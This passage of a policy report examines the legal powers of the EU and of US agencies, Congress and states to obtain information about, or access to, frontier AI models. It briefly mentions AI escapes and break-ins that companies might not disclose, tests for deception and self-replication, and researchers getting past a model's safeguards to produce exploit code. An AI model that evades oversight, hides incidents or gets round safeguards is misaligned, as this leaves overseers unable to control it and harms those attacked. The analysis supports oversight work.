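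The Commission also plans to build test facilities. Under its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, presented in July, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, would create a secure platform with simulated environments. The Commission says the platform will be used to test AI for cybersecurity and to teach operators in critical sectors to use it safely. ENISA would gain experience that the AI Office could use, though the platform is not meant for enforcing the Act. The plan also includes a "blueprint for structured access", meant to help public and private organisations obtain advanced models for their own defence.

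The plan does not oblige developers to supply those models. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as mostly recommendations and noted that Brussels was relying on negotiated access to American models. In the text of the plan, which is in the register of the Council of the EU, the Commission acknowledged that companies develop the most advanced abilities mainly outside the EU. As evidence of how quickly those abilities are growing, it cited research by UK AISI, which has had the access to leading models that EU officials were still negotiating for.

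### Hungary's proposal

Hungary has proposed that EU law go further and place independent evaluators inside the laboratories that develop the most advanced models. Its government made the proposal in a paper before a meeting of EU digital ministers, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published another article calling for slower development and new laws. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, said governments must act when the head of a leading laboratory publishes such an essay, and called on the EU to promote an international agreement.

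None of the other ministers Newsbomb quotes endorsed mandatory evaluators. Anne Le Hénanff of France wanted Europe to play a major part in creating a framework for AI safety, and Liisa Pakosta of Estonia called for a global understanding on risks such as autonomous weapons. Dariusz Standerski of Poland said legislation was not the solution and Europe should invest in cybersecurity. Karsten Wildberger of Germany took the companies' calls to slow down seriously but did not think the decision belonged to Europe, which is still trying to catch up with the leading models.

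Mandatory evaluators would address the main weakness in the Act that the July incidents exposed. They could watch a model during training and testing, when the Commission has the weakest case for demanding access, and could report an escape that the company had missed or chosen not to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators, so for them the change would mainly remove the freedom to withdraw. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to impose this duty, because the Act has an exclusion for research and testing. It would also have to decide how to bind a laboratory in California, where its officials have no right of entry.

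## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reporting order

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that the European Commission has questioned most closely, are American, and the US Defense Production Act (DPA) can also oblige them to answer questions. Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer private industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of the most advanced AI models to report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order lasted less than 15 months and led to one known survey of developers.

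### What section 705 allows

Section 705 appears as section 4555 of title 50 in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It gives the president four powers over "any person", which includes a company:

- to obtain information;
- to require reports and the keeping of records;
- to inspect books, records and other writings, as well as "premises or property";
- to take sworn testimony.

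The president may use these powers "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so an official questionnaire can be enough. Any demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the DPA. In 2003 Congress also allowed the president to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, carries out these industrial-base surveys under a 2012 executive order that delegated the president's power to the department.

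Before officials use section 705, an authorized person must define the inquiry's scope and purpose. Officials must also be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. The second condition matters for AI because CAISI already tests models by agreement.

Wilfully refusing a demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a large developer and far below the maximum under the EU AI Act, but the risk of prison and the involvement of a court give section 705 more force. If someone defies a subpoena, a federal court can order them to testify or produce documents and punish disobedience as contempt. The next section of the DPA lets the president ask a court for an injunction against any violation of the Act.

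The government must keep a company's answer confidential if the company asks for this or the president considers the information confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully discloses protected information faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to supply information.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Secretary to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (learned numbers), trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting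 software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if it had safeguards against such uses, such as training to refuse harmful requests.

Companies that were developing such a model, or intended to, had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
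- how the model had performed in red-teaming (structured attempts to find its flaws), and what the company had done to make it safer.

This was only a power to obtain information. Section 4.2 required developers to report test results but did not require any particular test, so a developer that had done little testing would have had few results to report.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This would show the government who had the equipment to train an advanced model, even if they had not started training one.

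Until Commerce set other technical conditions, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at exactly that speed would reach the general training threshold in under two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

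Real training runs do not reach a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40 per cent of it, the same run would take about 29 days. At full speed, the cluster could reach the much lower biological threshold in under 17 minutes, and 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, in about 28 hours. A developer could therefore have extra duties in Europe for a model that was too small to report in the United States.

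### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It described the survey later that year in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, but did not name the recipients or say how many there were. Some companies must have replied, because BIS explained what would happen to those that had "already submitted complete information". It mentioned no refusals.

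BIS did not publish what it learned either. Section 705 prevents officials from disclosing confidential answers, although BIS could have released totals that did not identify a company. The closest it came was a September 2024 estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. Even after a compulsory survey, it did not say publicly whether any did. It did note that the general threshold was higher than the computation used for all or virtually all models then in use.

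BIS had studied the AI industry before the survey, in a 1994 assessment, according to Bullock (2024) in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, explains that officials have mainly used section 705 for one-off studies, which usually end in a long report on the industry. The 2023 order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS needed a rule.

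### The rule BIS proposed

BIS published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Companies would email the agency on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year to report any training run above 10^26 operations and any large computing cluster, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send the companies questions.

| Step | Time allowed |
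|---|---|
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions that clarify a reply | 7 days, with a right to ask for more time |
| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Every quarter, for seven quarters after the last reportable activity |

The questions had to cover the subjects in the order but could go beyond them. BIS could therefore have asked which version of a model a company had tested, how long the tests had lasted and whether safeguards were switched on. The answers would have helped officials tell a weak model from a poorly tested one. Bullock considered this flexibility one of the rule's most important features, because the voluntary commitments then in place let companies choose what to share.

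The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals located in the United States. A foreign company that trained its models abroad would not have had to report, even if Americans used them. The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU.

BIS also proposed to change the order's definition of a large cluster, which had covered machines in a single data centre connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. The proposal raised the speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the single-site requirement, so that a company could not avoid reporting by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

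BIS estimated that the rule would take the new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total, but gave no cost in dollars. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time every quarter. That is a small burden for companies that can afford to train such models.

The quarterly schedule could still have left officials without information when they needed it. Suppose a company had nothing to report on 15 April, decided five days later to train a large model, and finished by the end of May. It might have released the model in June, but it would not have to notify BIS until 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would not be due until 14 August. Most developers plan large training runs much further ahead, so the six-month forecast would usually give earlier warning. But the rule did not require a company to wait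 for BIS before training or releasing a model.

The developers that commented accepted mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and wanted more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. This would have prevented BIS from using the reports to prepare regulation, for example.

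### Revocation, and the state of the Act

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order directing agencies to review their actions under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new policy. There is no public sign that BIS ever issued a final version of its rule, so no company ever had to file quarterly reports. Bullock had predicted in October 2024 that BIS probably would finalize the rule, but warned that a new administration might scrap the scheme.

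BIS has not announced what it did with the survey answers. Section 705 sets no date for returning or destroying information, and its protection of confidential answers does not depend on the executive order. The government therefore probably still has both the answers and a duty to keep them confidential. They would be of limited use now because they describe models that developers were building in early 2024.

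The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the power to do so, which lasts as long as the DPA remains in force. Congress has recently been extending the Act for a few months at a time. It expired on 30 September 2025. In November, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and later to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law, whose text the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in August, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The president signed that law on 2 September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported.

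The government has used the Act since then. In October President Trump announced that he would invoke it to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Industrial-base surveys also continue, and Newsroom America carried a Department of War announcement on 16 November that the department and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence. As of early December 2026, BIS could therefore still send AI developers another survey without a new law. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing would not prevent this, because it preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

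If Congress lets the Act expire on 11 December, section 705 may outlast the rest of it. By the section's own terms, the president would keep the power to obtain information for two years after the Act lapses, until December 2028, but only to enforce or administer the Act. Officials could still investigate whether a company had broken an earlier order. They would find it harder to justify a new survey of AI developers, because most of the powers it was meant to support would have ended.

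A House committee has approved a bill that would narrow section 705. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which has sponsors from both parties, would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion". Officials would have to show that a demand was necessary, and a company would have a stronger argument in court if the government could do without the information. For industry studies, the information would have to be "essential". The bill would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and bar officials from collecting sensitive personal information. The committee reported the bill in April, but in September Congress extended the existing Act instead.

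### Does an industrial-base survey cover safety tests?

Soon after President Biden signed the order, prominent Republicans argued that he had no authority to use a law about military production to regulate AI. No court decided the question before the order was revoked. It still matters because any future president who wants to require reports without asking Congress would probably rely on the same section.

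The DPA's reach depends largely on what "national defense" means. The definition originally covered military and atomic energy programmes. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems whose failure would badly harm security, the economy or public health. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that this expanding definition has turned the Act into a general tool of presidential economic policy. That complaint is about what the law should be, and the president can still rely on a broad definition if Congress has enacted one.

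BIS tried to connect each kind of information to the needs of the defence industry. The first two columns below summarise its reasons, and the third is an assessment of how closely each kind resembles what an ordinary industry survey collects.

| Information | BIS's reason for wanting it | Closeness to an industry survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who is training advanced models or has the hardware to do so | To decide whether the government should stimulate development | Very close: the question is about productive capacity |
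| Tests of safety and reliability | To find out whether manufacturers can safely build the models into aircraft, radar and other equipment | Close: the question is whether a component works |
| Protection of training and weights | To decide which models are secure enough for defence products | Close: a buyer would ask the same of any important supplier |
| Tests for help with biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication | To prepare for use of the models by adversaries, and decide whether to invest in defences | Loosest: the question is what somebody else could do with the product |

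The two sides differ most on the last row. A test showing that a model can help a novice grow a virus does not help the air force decide whether to use the model in a radar system. BIS argued that the government needs to know about the danger to decide whether industry should produce something to counter it. That is reasonable under a definition of national defense that includes homeland security. But the same argument would cover almost any dangerous product, and a judge might ask where the power ended.

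Bullock thinks the order was lawful. He points out that nothing in the DPA limits section 705 to one-off surveys or to the production of military goods, and that presidents of both parties have long used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comments on the rule that the DPA is an emergency law that officials should not use in ordinary times. Bullock accepts that using the Act in this way may be bad policy, but says that does not make it illegal. He also quotes a former federal judge, Jamie Baker, who predicted in 2021 that using section 705 to question AI companies would cause controversy but called the authority "strong".

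*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, reaches the opposite conclusion. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but stresses that a demand must serve the enforcement or administration of the DPA. In her view, the Act exists to make sure critical goods and services are available for national defence, whereas AI was not in short supply and the information the order collected seemed more useful for writing future regulations than for producing anything. She also argues that past presidents used the Act for tangible needs in an actual or foreseeable crisis, such as vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

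Mehra also invokes the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless the law is clear. Her evidence for this argument is weak. She acknowledges that she has no figures for the cost, but suggests that the need for specialist staff and possible product delays could make it significant. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year, for at most 15 large companies, which suggests that the cost would not be significant. BIS may have underestimated the burden, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for the reports to raise a major economic question.

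Mehra is also less persuasive in arguing that the order used the DPA to address general social harms, such as discrimination and job losses. The passages she quotes come from the order's opening sections on its purposes and principles. Section 4.2 is about the security of models and their dangerous capabilities, and BIS's proposed rule follows it closely. A court would look mainly at the reporting duty, although the government's lawyers would have to explain why the rest of the order had such different aims.

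Her test for a lawful order would be easier to meet than her criticism suggests. She would require a concrete link to national defence, a specific threat and a tangible defence need. She draws the first requirement from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which an appeals court required a clear connection between a presidential order and the purposes of the law behind it. But she thinks courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggests that a president could require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile cyberattacks. That would intrude more than President Biden's order, which required only the results of testing. She therefore objects more to the reasons given for the demand than to the use of the DPA on AI developers.

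Section 705 probably covers questions about a model's reliability and security that officials ask to assess the defence industry. The argument that it covers tests of dangerous abilities is weaker but still plausible, especially for hacking, since the Act expressly covers the protection of computer systems. Bullock thought a lawsuit unlikely because it would probably have to come from a company required to report, and no leading developer had objected to reporting itself. A company that had not promised to share the same information voluntarily might have been more willing to sue.

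### Could officials inspect a model?

Neither the survey nor the proposed rule asked for model access. But section 705 lets the president inspect "premises or property", and a company's model is arguably its property. If that reading is correct, the United States already has the legal power to access AI models. There is no public record of a president using the section this way, so any answer has to come from the text.

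The argument in favour starts with the statute's broad wording. Congress did not limit "property" to physical objects, and weights are a valuable file that a company owns, protects and can license. An evaluator cannot learn much from reading billions of numbers, so a useful inspection requires running the model. Officials would argue that the power to inspect a machine includes watching it operate.

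Opponents of this reading would reply that Congress put "property" next to "premises" and had factories and stockpiles in mind in 1950. Inspecting a machine is also different from operating it for a month. A serious evaluation may need hundreds of thousands of queries, a version of the model without safeguards, the developer's computers and its engineers' help. Section 705 does not expressly require a developer to provide such services or to build a version that does not exist. The EU's rules, by comparison, list the kinds of access that a provider may have to give.

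The condition that no other agency already has adequate data may be an even greater obstacle. If CAISI had tested a model by agreement, the developer could argue that BIS had no need to inspect it. The government could answer that CAISI's tests were too short or did not cover the relevant danger. A developer that had refused to let CAISI test its model could not make this argument, so the power would be easiest to use against a company that had not cooperated.

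Enforcing an inspection would also be less direct than enforcing a demand for documents. The court order that backs a subpoena can compel testimony and documents, but not access to premises or property. The president would probably have to seek an injunction under section 706, and the developer could then dispute the meaning of "inspection" or raise the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches before giving access. By the time a court decided, the model might be on sale or out of date.

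Even the protection for documents would not suit model weights. A company does not have to bring its records to officials if it gives them a certified copy or agrees with them on what the records contain. This is convenient for ordinary paperwork, but a complete copy of the weights is what a developer would be most reluctant to hand over. A developer ordered to open its model would want officials to agree to test it on the company's own servers, through interfaces much like those researchers have proposed for voluntary audits.

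Officials might have more success with the power to require reports. They could ask a developer to state how a named version of its model performed on a particular set of questions, with and without safeguards. If the company had not already run that test, it would have to do so, and it is uncertain whether "reports" includes producing new data. The government would not need access to the model, but it would have to trust the company's account of the results. Its main protection against a false account would be the threat of prosecution for wilful violations.

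### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 news outlets reported that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, which would not lift certain limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Because the dispute was about military use of Claude rather than testing it for dangerous abilities, the more relevant part of the Act was Title I, which lets the president require companies to give defence contracts and orders priority over all others. President Trump used Title I during the COVID-19 pandemic to direct General Motors, General Electric and other companies to make ventilators.

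| | Demanding supply (Title I) | Demanding inspection (section 705) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To obtain goods or services for national defence | To obtain information needed to administer the DPA |
| What the government would get from an AI developer | Use of the model for its own work | Answers, records and, on a broad reading, a chance to examine the model |
| What it would not get | A right to the developer's internal records or test results | A right to use the model in operations |
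| Main argument with the developer | Whether it must supply a model on terms it rejects | Whether the demand is necessary and whether "property" includes a model |

The Pentagon could probably show a clearer link to national defence than BIS could for its reports, because it wanted the product for military use. This would satisfy much of Mehra's test, but the Pentagon's demand was more intrusive. A company can answer a survey without changing its product or terms of sale, whereas supplying a model without its usual limits means losing control over how a customer uses it, and may require retraining if the limits are part of the weights. Whether Title I can force a company to make a product it has chosen not to make is a separate question from whether it can require the company to supply an existing product to the government first.

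The two powers could overlap in practice. A government that obtained Claude through a priority order could also test it, at least as a customer can. If the order covered a version without some of the usual safeguards, the government's testers might learn more than they could from the public product. They would still lack the company's internal results and any right to examine the weights or activations, which would require Anthropic's agreement or a broad reading of section 705.

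## Other American powers already in force

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use either of its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. This is the clearest case so far of the federal government compelling an AI developer to act, but the order controlled who could use the models and gave officials no right to examine them. Consumer-protection agencies, Congress and the states also have powers over AI developers, but these mostly yield documents and testimony.

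### The order of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order as an "is informed" letter. BIS, the Commerce agency that surveyed AI developers in 2024, uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation requires, and that BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

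The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

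Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in News Times, 2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are far heavier than those for defying a demand under the Defense Production Act.

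The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

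An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). The second is a poor fit because it concerns particular countries, and the order applied to foreigners from every country.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is accurate,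 this technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, but the finding does not show what a more determined attacker could have done with a similar one.

Anthropic says it worked with the US government and UK AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis. CAISI tests models by agreement, so a developer that volunteers access now has to consider that CAISI's findings might support an order against its product.

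### What ended the suspension

Anthropic's technical staff and government officials were in almost daily contact after the order. On 26 June Lutnick let the company supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. This let the department decide who could be Anthropic's customer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had just accepted a similar limit on GPT-5.6, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

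Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models.

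None of these undertakings expressly gives officials access to a model. On the same day, Anthropic promised access in its own announcement. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it said it would give chosen government partners "expanded early access" to the model and its safeguards before broad release, and would supply staff and computing power to help with the tests. It described its commitments as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the order.

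CAISI also tested the improved safeguards before Fable 5 returned, and agreed with Anthropic that they were extremely strong. After the dispute, officials therefore had a promise of more access than before, although no known term of the settlement required it. But the word "releases" in Lutnick's letter is vague enough to cover early access, and the letter may have contained terms that the press did not quote.

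### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control. The first is the model weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault.

The second is the model's output. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter controlled the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help make.

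The third is any use of the model, which Anthropic understood the order to cover. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS published opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote use within export law, which suggests its members thought the government lacked this power.

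Commerce's best reply is that a foreign competitor could use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Over time, this can transfer some of the original's abilities without anyone copying the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. A company in the United States may give a foreigner a program in the form that a computer runs, even though an expert could laboriously work back from it to something like the source code. If that risk does not make sharing the program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make every conversation with a model one.

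No court has decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a later challenger would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority altogether or breached the Constitution.

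A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 does not settle the question either. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes controls on the remote use of advanced chips and servers, not on sending questions to an American model. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put controls on model weights and which BIS had already said it would not enforce.

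### Could export controls open a model?

Commerce might be able to use its control over exports to get access to models. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so it could allow a developer to serve foreign customers if the developer lets CAISI test a version without safeguards. The 2018 Act also lets the department demand records and inspect items under its control. If a model is such an item, officials could argue that they may examine it, though this would raise the same doubts about what "inspect" means as the Defense Production Act does. Nothing in the published accounts of the June letters suggests that Lutnick tried either method.

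The pressure would also weaken if developers found a way to verify their users' nationality. A company could then keep selling to Americans while it fought the order, whereas Anthropic lost its whole market for both models within hours.

At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the route that the June executive order describes as voluntary. He also said that BIS can issue such a letter without the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that it would need for a licence, so a developer that refuses could receive one the same afternoon. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out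 in statute.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. One of its two main ways of obtaining information is section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting anyone of a breach. It used this power in January 2024 to ask about large technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots.

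The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, when it suspects a breach. Section 20 of the FTC Act lets it require documents, tangible things, written answers and sworn testimony.

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026, and Walker (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand. Curi (2026) first reported the demands the next day in *Scoop*, and an FTC spokesperson then confirmed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans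 to question senior executives under oath and to send demands to other organisations. It can compel testimony only for its own investigation, although CBS News wrote that it could make the companies testify before Congress.

The inquiry has to stay within consumer law. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, but the best-known victim of the July break-ins was another company, Hugging Face. Deception may be easier to prove if a developer advertised its agents as safe while its own records showed otherwise. Both theories give the FTC a reason to ask what the company knew about its models, but no obvious reason to test whether a model could help someone make a virus.

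The FTC could perhaps demand a model, because the FTC Act's definition of documentary material includes electronic files and other stored data, which describes a file of weights fairly well. But the Act, like section 705 of the Defense Production Act, does not expressly require a company to run the model for investigators. The published accounts of the October demands mention only documents and testimony.

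A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency must get a court order, and the company risks being held in contempt only if it disobeys that order. The FTC may gain more access to a company's systems through a settlement than through an investigation. Its settlements often last 20 years and require regular assessments by an outside expert, and it has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data.

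### Congress

In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A senator acting alone can only ask for information. Compelling an answer requires a subpoena from a committee or subcommittee, and the inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether a new law is needed.

Senate rules allow committees to require witnesses and "correspondence, books, papers, and documents". A committee could therefore obtain test results and question the engineers who produced them, but it would struggle to argue that those words cover running a model for several weeks. Defying a subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

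Developers have a particular reason to resist Congress, because committees can publish what they receive and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in a hearing. If an engineer tells a committee how a safeguard works, attackers could learn it too.

Members of Congress can also question officials. Six days after the June order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised concerns with Commerce about what it called a significant new use of export controls. At a budget hearing, Kessler described how BIS made the decision.

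### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer-protection laws, usually with powers like the FTC's to demand documents and testimony. Eight of them sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Earlier that year, Florida had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which the Future of Life Institute called the first criminal investigation of an AI company.

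A government can get more access to a model by suing the developer than by investigating it. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side may "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information and objects that the other side holds, and many states have similar rules. An attorney general who claimed that a chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves could ask the judge to let an expert run the version those teenagers used. Developers have already had to show opponents in court some of their internal material. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case, for example, OpenAI let the newspaper's side search its training data on machines that OpenAI provided.

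A lawsuit is one of the clearer ways to get access to a model under existing American law, but it is slow and the access is narrow. Any test of the model has to be relevant to the claims in the case, and a judge can limit it to protect trade secrets or spare the company an excessive burden. Testing also usually happens long after the model's release, when the alleged harm has already occurred.

### State laws on advanced models

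California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at developers of advanced models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
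| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, including later modification | The same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
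| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Must an official or auditor get access to the model? | No | No |

Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. California's law also requires a company to disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators when it releases a model. A company that involved none can comply by saying so. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

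The access that a law like Illinois's SB 315 adds depends mainly on whether it requires an outside audit, and on whether the auditor may test the model or only read the company's records.

### SB 53 and the seven questions

SB 53 has been in force the longest of the three, and it shows how much a state can require without asking for access.

1. Who holds the power? The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Act does not let either of them test a model or appoint somebody to do so.

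2. What triggers it? A developer comes within the Act when it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations. The state does not have to suspect anything. The model planned by Halden, the imaginary company, would fall below the threshold.

3. What must the developer hand over? It gives the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and reports of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The duty to report on internal use reaches models that the company has not released, which is where the European Commission's powers are most doubtful. But the company chooses the tests, the version of the model and the level of detail.

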